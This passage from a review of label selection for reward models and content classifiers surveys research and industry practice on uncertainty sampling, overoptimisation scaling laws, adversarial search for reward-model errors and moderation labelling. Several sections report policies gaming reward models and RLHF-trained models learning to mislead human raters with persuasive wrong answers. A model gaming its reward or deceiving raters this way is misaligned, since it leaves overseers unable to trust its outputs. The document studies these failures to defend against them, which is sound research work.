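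The program sends a pair to the judge when u exceeds a threshold, and the judge either picks the better answer or declares a tie. A familiar pair on which raters are evenly split has a low u, so the reward model handles it. Xu and colleagues argue that a stronger judge would add little on such pairs.

The system was tested on two benchmarks that differed from its training data. On RewardBench, the reward model alone was right on 87.3 per cent of items and the judge alone on 92.3 per cent. On RM-Bench, the reward model alone scored 68.0 per cent and the judge alone 88.1 per cent.

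| Benchmark | Share of pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

On RewardBench, sending 274 uncertain pairs to the judge worked about as well as sending 1,270 random ones. The saving in time was proportionally smaller than the saving in pairs, because the judge took longer on uncertain pairs. Processing the benchmark took about 540 seconds with either 719 uncertain pairs or 1,270 random pairs sent to the judge, and the result was 1.5 percentage points better with the uncertain pairs.

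Some of the reward model's mistakes fell below the threshold for sending a pair to the judge. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the style of the answers is misleading, the reward model got 45 per cent right, which is worse than guessing. Sending 44 per cent of all pairs to the judge raised this to 65 per cent, but the judge alone scored 79 per cent.

Xu and colleagues also used the system to train a policy, so the reward model had to score outputs that changed during training. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1 per cent with no judge. When about 18 per cent of the comparisons went to the judge, the win rate was 29.8 per cent if the program sent uncertain pairs and 28.5 per cent if it sent random ones. On another benchmark, random pairs did slightly better at the smallest number of calls to the judge, so the benefit of sending uncertain pairs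 is less clear for the policy than for accuracy.

The system uses each verdict once and does not train the reward model on it. The results therefore show that uncertainty can be used to find many of a reward model's mistakes on unfamiliar pairs, but not that labelling those pairs and training on the verdicts would make the model more accurate on later pairs. Xu and colleagues suggest adding that training, and sending the most uncertain pairs to people.

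### Writing items that the pool lacks

When the pool contains none of the new items, a developer can still try to train a predictor that is more accurate on them. In *Mitigating Sampling Bias and Improving Robustness in Active Learning*, Krishnan, Sinha and colleagues (2021) chose which clear CIFAR-10 photographs to label, then tested the trained classifiers on blurred ones. Their method, SCAL, was more accurate on the blurred photographs than the other methods. But SCAL also changes how the network learns, by pulling images of the same class together in its internal representation. The researchers attribute the result to this better representation, so the result is weak evidence for SCAL's rule for choosing what to label.

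Another option is to create the missing items. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, did this with a method called ReQueST. It first trains a generator on recorded behaviour, which learns what situations look like and how actions change them. The program then searches for an imagined sequence of behaviour, b, that maximises

J(b) + λ log p(b)

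The score J(b) measures how useful a label would be, and p(b) is the probability the generator gives to the sequence. A larger λ keeps the sequence more realistic. The program uses four versions of J in turn. One gives high scores to behaviour that a committee disagrees about, another to behaviour with a high predicted reward, a third to behaviour with a low predicted reward, and a fourth to behaviour unlike anything already labelled. A user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward model trains on these labels.

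In one test, an agent moved around a square with a goal in the lower left corner and a trap towards the upper right. During training, the agent started in the lower left and rarely came near the trap. At test time it started in the upper right and had to get around the trap to reach the goal. Reward models trained on the agent's real behaviour never learned about the trap, and agents using them failed 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST could select any position in the square for labelling, and its agent never entered the trap.

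Most of that difference came from being able to ask about new positions at all. When Reddy and colleagues labelled random positions from anywhere in the square, the reward model still learned, though more slowly than with the four scores. In a car racing game, the scores had a larger advantage over random imagined behaviour.

ReQueST can use items from outside the pool, but only those its generator can produce. In a test with handwritten digits, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4. The researchers had trained the generator on images of all ten digits, so it could produce the ones missing from the training environment. A generator trained without any medical questions might not be able to produce them.

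Realism is another difficulty. The trap test required imagined positions that the agent could not have reached so quickly, but results in the racing game were best when every sequence was physically possible. All the labels came from simulated users, and real people may not be able to make sense of a strange image.

### Measuring accuracy after a shift

A developer also needs labels to find out how well a predictor works on the new items. Active testing is meant to reduce the number of labels needed by choosing which test items to label. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) uses a second model to predict the size of the tested model's error on each unlabelled item. The method averages these predictions over the whole pool to estimate the overall error. It requests labels where the second model is uncertain in ways that could change that estimate, then retrains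 the second model on those labels.

The researchers trained a classifier on 2,000 handwritten digits with every seven removed, then tested it on 60,000 digits that included sevens. It was about 86 per cent accurate. Roughly one digit in ten is a seven, so sevens probably account for most of its mistakes.

The helper was initially trained on the same data, so it had not seen a seven either. When Kossen and colleagues never updated it, neither their new method nor an older one, which labels items with a high predicted error and then reweights them, estimated the error better than random test labels did. With regular retraining, both methods did better than random labels. The new method first selected many sevens for labelling, then moved on to other digits once it had a good estimate of the error on sevens. Christiano and colleagues had kept updating their human predictor in 2018 for a similar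 reason.

A developer who checks the method only on familiar items might not notice that the helper needs updating, because a helper that is never updated can work well on them. In Kossen and colleagues' tests without any shift, such a helper gave better estimates than 50 random labels did, without using any test labels.

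## Tests on outputs that exploit the predictor's errors

Unlike a change of users or topics, training a policy against a reward model steers outputs towards the reward model's errors. Suppose each predicted score is an output's true quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error follow normal distributions with the same variance. An output that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points better than average and overrated by 2 points. Picking the highest score out of many candidates therefore selects for error as much as for quality, and training a policy to score well has a similar effect.

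Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and point out that errors of this kind only make real gains smaller than predicted ones. Quality falls while the score rises only if the errors get worse as the policy moves away from the outputs that raters judged. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy persistently exploited this, and its training collapsed.

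### Rising scores and falling quality

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a simulated rater. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 90,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised against the small models, either by picking the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the large model.

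With both methods, the large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For the best of n answers, the gain in the large model's score follows the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, so it measures the amount of optimisation. α sets how fast quality rises at the start, and β sets how strongly the errors reduce it later. For reinforcement learning, the formula is R = d(α − β log d).

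If α is 1 and β is 0.25, picking the best of about 150 answers gives the largest gain, 1. Picking the best of 22,000 would reduce the gain to 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully on values up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. The usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from that model, had the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve quality at any given distance, though this result may depend on the training settings.

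DPO and similar methods have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

### How much more labels help

Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the quality of the optimised outputs and reduced over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same set four times instead of once made no difference.

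Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gain in true quality can be at most

σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence that the developer allows. The spread of true quality among outputs is σ, and p is the share of all possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Either K or the logarithm limits the gain, whichever is smaller. Letting the policy move further than the labels can support only adds risk, so K should grow about as fast as log M.

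They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and predictors of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each predictor, they recorded the largest true gain from using it to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. As the number of error-free comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, √log M accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in this gain, while a straight line in M accounted for less than 60 per cent. The gain clearly grows slowly with M, but the exact shape of the curve is uncertain because log M without the square root fitted almost as well.

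If the formula holds, a rule that saves a third of the labels adds little quality. With p at a half, going from 20,000 to 30,000 comparisons would raise the largest possible gain by about 2 per cent. Because the gain grows so slowly, a small improvement can also look like a huge saving in labels. A method that raised the gain by 10 per cent would match an eightfold increase in labels.

The theorem covers only pairs chosen without information about their quality. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive choice to future work. They also only picked or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

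### Fresh labels in repeated rounds

Collecting comparisons on the current policy's outputs puts labels where the predictor's errors now matter. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments suggested this, since collecting labels only at the start gave much worse results.

Gao and colleagues calculated that covering the same total distance d in k rounds instead of one, with a new reward model for each round, would raise the final gain by βd log k. Each extra round would add less than the one before, with the second adding 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. They did not test this formula, which assumes that α and β stay the same throughout.

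Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a simulated rater. In each round, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model, and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it. Over-optimisation tended to shrink each round, but a small amount remained after the fourth. With most versions of the method, improvement slowed after three rounds.

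In the first round, strong optimisation pushed the rater's average score below zero. In the fourth, the score stayed positive even when the reward model was trained only on the newest comparisons. That reward model had no more labels than the first one, so the improvement probably came from labelling more relevant outputs. The pairs were ordinary samples from the latest policy, so the policy's training, rather than a selection rule, determined which outputs were likely to be labelled.

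Keeping the comparisons from every round worked better still. Averaging the scores of all the reward models did no better than using the latest one, although combining them helped more when they were larger. Restarting the policy from the original model in each round gave the best results, because over-optimised policies were hard to repair.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that repeated rounds of training can also reinforce the reward model's errors. The policy's outputs determine what the next reward model learns from, so if they come from a region that the current one misjudges, retraining can strengthen the errors that the policy is exploiting. In a small simulation, where the reward model learned from a sliding window of 50 outputs, the policy first moved towards the best possible output and then drifted away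 from it. The drift was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences, and a larger reward model could substantially reduce it.

The remedy lowers the scores of outputs that the reward model seems to overrate. One version uses the latest retraining to identify overrating. If new labels have just reduced an output's predicted lead over its rival, the method treats the lead as still too large. In a test with a one-billion-parameter language model, an AI judge preferred this version on 242 prompts and ordinary repeated training on 201, with 374 ties. Another version, which used the simulated rater's preferences to correct the candidates' scores, won 440 to 256. This correction is more accurate, but it would require many more judgements from human raters.

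### Searching for errors before the policy finds them

Repeated rounds of labelling catch the predictor's mistakes only after a policy has started to exploit them. A developer can instead search for overrated outputs in advance and add them to the training set. This search is another selection rule, which favours outputs that the predictor seems to misjudge badly. The developer can generate such outputs rather than wait for them to appear in a pool, but until they are labelled, the search needs some other sign that the predictor is wrong.

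*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a second reward model to find answers that exploit the first one's errors. Its method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write answers that the first model scores above average and the second scores very low. Query by committee also searches for disagreement between models, but Adv-RM searches only for answers that the second model scores lower, and it makes the disagreement extreme. In a simulation, the correlation between the two models' disagreement and answer quality was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on the answers that the search produced.

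The search also worked on three large, publicly released reward models. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. For comparison, the researchers trained a policy for too long on the same reward models. Four people then judged 50 pairs of answers from each method without knowing which method had produced them. They confirmed that the reward model had scored the worse answer higher in 100 per cent of the search's pairs for one model, 83 per cent for another and 79 per cent for the third, compared with 18 to 24 per cent of the pairs from the overtrained policies.

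These people checked only the search, and nobody labelled the new training pairs. Bukharin and colleagues instead assumed that an answer from the search was worse than an ordinary answer with an above-average score, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons. If the assumption failed as often as it did for the third model, about 200 of those pairs would have unreliable labels.

They then trained a new reward model and searched it for errors too. They stopped after two rounds, when the search no longer succeeded. In tests with reward models trained on real human preferences, policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as before. In the simulation, the policies' best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality declined later and by less. The process took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

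The method closest to a random baseline added answers to other prompts as the worse examples, which at least doubled the size of the training set. It did well, but training was less stable than with Adv-RM.

The search misses errors that both reward models share. In the simulation, the two models had learned from the same comparisons in a different order, so a bias in those comparisons would probably affect both. If both models overrate an answer, nothing leads the search to select it. Pair C in the earlier example was similar, because the committee agreed about it. Other errors may therefore remain when the search stops succeeding.

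*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, which uses a single reward model. REFORM starts from existing human comparisons and selects the 5 per cent on which the reward model agrees most strongly with the rater, about 2,100 pairs in one dataset and 3,800 in the other. Uncertainty sampling would choose these pairs last. A language model then writes variants of the preferred answers that the reward model scores too low, and variants of the rejected answers that it scores too high. REFORM adds a variant to the training data if the variant reverses the predicted winner.

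REFORM can find confident mistakes because it checks predictions against a known human verdict. The variants keep that verdict without being relabelled by a person, so a rewritten good answer needs to still be good. To make this likely, a policy trained on the human preferences writes the good variants, and a policy trained on the reversed preferences writes the bad ones. On average, padding, repetition, misspellings and capital letters misled the reward models less often after retraining, and accuracy on unaltered test pairs stayed about the same.

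### New errors in place of the old ones

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested whether such repairs last. They trained a language model to act as a counsellor, using a reward model fitted to about 30,000 examples based on psychologists' annotations. The reward kept rising, but the language model's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. By then, about 60 per cent of replies began with "Okay". In a similar experiment with fiction, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic".

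In a separate run, another language model had identified 20 habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. Baldo and colleagues used these habits to build about 15,000 new pairs in which the worse answer showed at least one of them. They trained a new reward model on the old and new data, then trained a policy against it. The MindEval score again rose and then fell, and most of the habits that appeared were new.

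An ordinary accuracy test did not reveal either problem. The old reward model was right on 78.5 per cent of test comparisons and the new one on 78.6 per cent.

The way the researchers built the new pairs may be part of the problem. No psychologist judged them, and the better reply in each pair was one that the old reward model had scored highly. The new model could therefore inherit any of the old model's errors that were missing from the list of habits. Using 15,000 human judgements might have worked better.

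Baldo and colleagues' own method keeps the reward model fixed and changes the penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent replies and can describe a new habit that the reward model seems to favour. A second model checks every reply for the habits on the current list, and each match lowers the reply's score by half a point. The final MindEval score with this method was 3.80. The model that described the habits also judged the benchmark, but a different judge ranked the two methods the same way. The method needs no further human labels, so it depends on the language model to recognise what is undesirable.

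### Failures that people wrote and labelled

A developer who collects human labels does not have to assume which outputs are bad. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used such labels in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They trained a classifier to predict, from a short passage of fiction, whether the last sentence introduced an injury to a character. The classifier filtered the output of a story-writing model, and the researchers treated every missed injury as a serious failure.

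The researchers started with 166,210 labelled passages. Contractors then wrote passages that they believed contained an injury but the classifier rated as safe. They worked unaided at first and later used software that suggested wording changes. A language model also paraphrased some of the contractors' earlier passages. Other people labelled the results.

Assuming a label instead of asking labellers for it can be risky. The labellers found an injury in only 46 per cent of the first training batch that contractors wrote, and in 21 per cent of the paraphrases. If Ziegler and colleagues had assumed that every submission contained an injury, most of those labels would have been wrong. REFORM and Adv-RM handle other kinds of text and have their own safeguards, so their error rates may be much lower.

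The researchers compared the original classifier with three later ones, each trained on one more kind of adversarial passage than the one before. All four learned from the same number of passages, because the adversarial ones replaced ordinary ones. With the software, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes to find one in the last. Without the software, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes. Most passages that fooled the last classifier also fooled the earlier ones, so the training does not seem to have created many new weaknesses.

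Of 100,033 new ordinary passages, 2,447 contained an injury. The original classifier missed only two of these, which left almost no room for improvement. The last classifier also missed two, and one of the versions in between missed three. The low miss rate came largely from a very strict threshold, which also rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages.

Two misses are compatible with a true rate from about 0.01 to 0.3 per cent, so this test could not show which classifier was better. A developer who tested only on ordinary passages would have concluded that the adversarial labels had not helped.

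A classifier can still fail against other kinds of search even if finding its failures takes twice as long. The researchers used different approaches and found more blatant failures than the contractors had. The story-writing model was also never trained against the classifier, and a policy trained to get past it could try far more variations than a contractor can in half an hour.

### The cost on ordinary items

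Training on adversarial items can make a predictor worse at ordinary ones. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik et al., 2021) found that models trained on such items did worse on other data. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace et al., 2022) found gains after many rounds. Variety may explain the difference. A single round can collect many examples of one weakness, but once the model has trained on them, annotators have to look for other weaknesses.

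Bukharin and colleagues' results fit this explanation. About 1,000 adversarial pairs gave the best policies, and adding more pairs made the policies worse, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety. The effect on ordinary accuracy was mixed even with the better reward model. Its overall score on RewardBench rose from 83.3 to 84.0 per cent, and its score on difficult chat questions rose from 61.2 to 64.0 per cent, but its score on easier chat questions fell from 97.2 to 96.1 per cent.

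Ziegler and colleagues found no drop in performance on ordinary passages, although adversarial passages made up about 11 per cent of the last classifier's training set. A modest share of varied failures in the training set therefore need not do much harm. The right share for a reward model is harder to judge, because the model has to rank good answers as well as reject bad ones.

Working time may be the larger burden. At 13 minutes each, finding 1,000 failures takes about 217 hours, not counting the time to check the labels. People could make about 2,600 ordinary comparisons in the same time, at the five minutes per comparison that Gleave and Irving assumed. Each new failure also takes longer to find as the predictor improves.

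### When the output misleads the rater

Searching for errors can help only if raters recognise bad outputs. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out a second source of over-optimisation, in which raters choose outputs that only appear to match what they want. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found a similar problem with language models. Training on human feedback made their outputs more convincing to people but no more correct.

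Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, both before and after training. Raters accept 90 per cent of the correct answers and, before training, 40 per cent of the wrong ones, so they accept 65 per cent overall. If training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that raters accept 60 per cent of them, overall acceptance rises to 75 per cent. A predictor that matched the raters perfectly would score the policy higher after training.

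Active learning could produce such a predictor with fewer labels, but it would not correct the raters' mistakes. The models in a committee trained on enough of these verdicts would all give the persuasive answers high scores, so a search based on disagreement would miss them. Raters would probably approve any that did reach them. Repeated rounds could make the problem worse, because each approval trains the reward model to give higher scores to the same kind of wrong answer.

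Most experiments on over-optimisation rely on a simulated rater and cannot detect this failure. Detecting it requires evidence that does not depend on the rater's first impression, such as an answer key, an automated test, or a slower check by an expert. But experts can disagree. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly about language models' replies even with a shared rubric.

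Selection could still help the developer decide which answers should get these more expensive checks. The developer could adapt Charusaie and colleagues' method for learning where an expert makes mistakes, and train a second predictor on cases where the raters' verdicts turned out to be wrong. This would require enough answers whose correctness someone can establish independently. Such answers are easy to obtain for code or arithmetic, but there may be very few for advice about a patient's distress.

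## What developers do in practice

Companies that run moderation filters and chatbots choose items for labelling from live traffic and have people judge them. They have published the most detail about classifiers that predict whether a person would say a text breaks a written policy, and much less about how they choose the chatbot outputs that people compare.

### OpenAI's moderation filter

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that OpenAI built to detect sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Some of these are very rare. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04 per cent included self-harm and 0.017 per cent included hateful threats.

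To find texts worth labelling, OpenAI drew a large random sample of its traffic, masked personal information and scored every text with the latest classifier. It then picked texts in three ways:

- at random, so that part of the training set still resembled the traffic
- at random from those with a high score in some category, which were probably undesirable
- by uncertainty sampling.

Only the random picks can catch undesirable texts that the classifier confidently rates as harmless.

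Markov and colleagues compared this mixture with purely random choice. Both versions started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data and went through three rounds. In each round, the program scored 500,000 texts from live traffic and chose about 2,000 for labelling. For four of the eight categories, the table shows how many of the chosen texts belonged to each.

| Category | Random choice | Mixture |
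|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |

At these rates, 6,000 labels would yield about 111 examples of self-harm with the mixture and five with random selection. The classifier improved more with the mixture in every category, and the researchers report an improvement of up to tenfold in rare ones.

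This is unusually good evidence from a working system, because both versions had the same number of labels and the test texts came from real traffic. The tenfold figure is less certain. The researchers describe only one run of each version, and the test set had only about 5,500 texts. If they drew those texts at random, only about five concerned self-harm. They also measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to zero for a poor classifier of a rare category, so a tenfold rise can start from a very low score.

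The experiment also tested the mixture as a whole, so most of the gain could have come from labelling high-scoring texts and little from uncertainty sampling. In legal document review, where relevant documents are also rare, the two approaches did about equally well.

OpenAI found hardly any examples of some subcategories even after several rounds of selection, so it had GPT-3 write more and sent them to people for labelling. But labelled examples from real traffic were hard to replace. A classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples and 69,000 synthetic ones scored 0.086 out of 1 on self-harm. Adding 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's traffic raised the score to 0.621.

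OpenAI also used selection to check its raters. Auditors looked at ten texts per category that raters had marked as undesirable and ten to which the classifier gave a more than 50 per cent chance of being undesirable. Random checks revealed little, because nearly every text was harmless and correctly marked. The researchers also occasionally split the training set in two, trained a classifier on each half and looked for labels in the other half that differed from its predictions. If more than 30 per cent of a sample of these labels were wrong, people relabelled all of them.

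### Google's confusing advertisements

Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a method that Google uses to detect unsafe advertisements, such as clickbait. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads a description of clickbait and labels a large set of advertisements as clickbait or benign.
2. The program groups similar advertisements, separately for each label, and looks for clickbait groups that overlap with benign ones.
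3. Within each overlap, it finds pairs of close neighbours with different labels and sends them to experts. If there are too many pairs, it favours those that cover more of the range of advertisements.
4. The program randomly divides the experts' labels into a set for training the model and a set for testing it.
5. The process repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or until it stops improving.

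Krause and Chang measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two raters each call 5 per cent of advertisements clickbait. They would agree on 90.5 per cent by chance, so if they agree on 95 per cent, kappa is only 0.47.

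The experiment used two small Gemini models and two tasks, one harder than the other. For each task, Krause and Chang trained one version of each model on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers and another on about 250 to 450 labels from experts. The table gives each version's agreement with experts.

| Model and task | Crowd labels | Selected expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
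| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

With several hundred times fewer labels, the larger model did much better and the smaller one did about as well as before. The easier task took about 1,300 expert verdicts, counting two per advertisement and including the test items. These verdicts would cost less in total than the crowd labels unless each one cost more than about 75 times as much as a crowd label.

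But the labellers, the amount of clickbait, and the way the program chose advertisements all changed at once. The crowd workers' agreement with the experts was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one, so better labels could explain much of the gain. Krause and Chang say the method needs expert labels with a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably.

The balance of the data may matter as much. About 5 per cent of the crowd-labelled advertisements were positive examples, compared with about 40 per cent of the selected ones. The number of positive examples therefore fell by a factor of roughly 30 to 50. A model trained on few positives will tend to predict few, which lowers its kappa on a test set that contains many. The test items came from the selected set, so the results do not show how well either version handles ordinary advertisements.

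A comparison with expert labels on randomly chosen advertisements would help, although 400 random advertisements would include fewer than four cases of clickbait. A fairer baseline would have experts label a random sample of the advertisements that the first model classified as clickbait, and some that it classified as benign. This would show whether searching for confusing neighbours helps.

The method also depends on the first model's labels. If that model labels every example of a new kind of clickbait benign, those examples may have no neighbours with the opposite label, in which case the program will not send them to experts. Krause and Chang report that larger models in production need up to 10,000 times less data, with equal or better quality, but give no figures for those systems.

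### Comparisons on the newest model

Published accounts of feedback on chatbot outputs are most detailed for the early models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons in three stages. The first 44,000 comparisons about helpfulness used answers from an early assistant. For the next 52,000, the assistant usually wrote 16 answers at a time and a reward model picked the best to show. The last 22,000 used policies trained with reinforcement learning, which the researchers updated roughly every week for about five weeks. Such training makes a policy's answers less varied, so the researchers often showed people answers from several versions at once.

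They then trained two policies on equal numbers of comparisons, one using only comparisons from the first stage and the other using an even mixture from all three. Crowd workers clearly preferred the second policy. This supports the simulated experiments in which fresh outputs worked better than old ones, and here people both provided the labels and judged the policies.

The result does not isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because the mixture also included answers picked by the reward model. The group of crowd workers also changed during the project, and the researchers think its quality probably improved, so the later labels may have been better. Crowd workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63 per cent of the time.

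When Anthropic collected data on harmful outputs, crowd workers tried to provoke the assistant and chose the more harmful of two answers, and the conversation continued from that answer. As an unintended result, the reward model learned what to avoid, but its training data contained few examples of good replies to difficult requests. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

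Meta used a similar schedule on a larger scale. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two versions of the model, which used different randomness settings to vary the answers. Meta gathered new comparisons with the latest versions before each round of training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds for the successor to Llama 2, with pairs of answers from two different models that could have different strengths, such as coding.

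These schedules keep the labels close to the policy's current outputs, but they do not select pairs by a predictor's uncertainty. The developers discarded some near-ties they had already paid to label. Anthropic dropped comparisons with the weakest preference rating, and Meta removed pairs with similar answers when it trained Llama 3's reward model. Llama 2's safety reward model was right on 94 per cent of safety comparisons that raters called "significantly better" and 55 per cent of those they called "negligibly better" or were unsure about. Meta argued that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the policy. A rule that favours near-ties would probably use more labels on pairs that these developers considered less useful.

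### What recent model reports disclose

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examines public documents on six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Chalkidis found that details of how developers select prompts and filter data are mostly missing, and that most of the available information comes from the early papers. In 2022, OpenAI described taking prompts from users of its API, removing duplicates and limiting the number of prompts per user. Chalkidis found no such information for GPT-4 and later models. Google says only that it aimed to cover its safety policies and uses for Gemini 1.5, and he found nothing for the open Gemma models.

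Alibaba reports that it tagged prompts for Qwen2 by topic and type, then selected a set for variety and complexity. In a later stage of training, a reward model picked the best and worst of the policy's answers, and Alibaba trained the policy on those pairs with DPO. Picking the best and worst answers resembles the large-gap rules, but no person judged the pairs.

System cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model, add little about how developers choose outputs for human feedback. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 says that workers on outside platforms help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses almost the same sentence. Neither card's section on these workers explains how Anthropic chooses the outputs they see. Adversarial testing implies that people search for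 some outputs deliberately, but Anthropic could have chosen the others at random, by classifier score or by uncertainty.

OpenAI says the training data for GPT-5.6 includes information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate". Its summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content, published under the EU's AI Act, lists human-generated text among broad categories of data. Neither description covers how OpenAI chooses which outputs people judge. OpenAI may use active learning without mentioning it, or may have tried it and given it up.

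Other companies describe ways to find cases without starting from a predictor's uncertainty. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them* says that its teams took action on more than four times as many user reports in 2025 as in 2024. Such reports can reveal the classifier's confident mistakes, but they are not a random sample, because people report only what they notice and object to. Google attributes the increase to faster processing and does not say whether the reports become training labels.

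Shopify started with a small set of human labels for its assistant, Sidekick, and combined it with data from real use. This made the model less stable, because similar requests appeared in both sets with opposite labels. The company then used the small set as examples for a panel of language models, which judged the conversations from real use, instead of buying more human labels. In a system like this, people label few items, but a mistake in one human label can affect thousands of automatic labels.

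### What deployment reports leave out

Accounts like these can show that a method works at scale, with real traffic and paid raters. They seldom show how many labels selection saved, because few companies spend an equal budget labelling random items for comparison. Companies also have little reason to publish methods that failed, so success looks more common than it is.

*Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* surveyed 144 people who work on language processing and collected details of 33 projects with human annotators since 2020, which may include unpublished ones. Uncertainty sampling was the most common selection rule, and 39 per cent of the projects stopped when the budget ran out. Participants considered 91 per cent of the projects successful, but thought active learning had been effective in only 67 per cent.

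These figures probably favour active learning, since the researchers invited 601 authors of papers on the subject to take part. The ratings are also impressions, and a team that never tried random choice has no direct way to know what its rule saved. Only two projects used a model with a billion parameters or more, so the survey contains little evidence about models of the size used for chatbots.

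Developers can compare selection with random choice in a live system. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a website where users chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better one. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. The site collects more votes on models that perform similarly, because their order is harder to establish, and its developers report that an adaptive version of this rule did better than random sampling. But they use the rule to choose which two models to compare so that the ranking is stable, not to choose individual outputs or train a reward model.

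A company that already labels some random items, as OpenAI did, could make a similar comparison cheaply. If it labels 20,000 texts a month, including 2,000 random ones, it can train one classifier on the random texts and another on 2,000 selected ones. It would also need a separate test set, which is hard to build for rare content because a random sample may contain almost none of it.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a method for measuring rare content that would also help here. A classifier's risk scores affect how likely each item is to be sampled, but they don't exclude any items or serve as labels. Importance weighting corrects for the uneven sampling, so the estimate can account for violations to which the classifier gave low risk scores.

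A language model labels the sampled items using instructions that experts have reviewed, and the researchers keep checking its decisions against a set of trusted labels. They report that this produces decisions comparable to those from human review alone, about 15 times faster and at less than a tenth of the cost. That makes daily measurement affordable, but the estimate will be too low if the language model and the classifier both miss the same kind of violation and the trusted labels include no examples of it.
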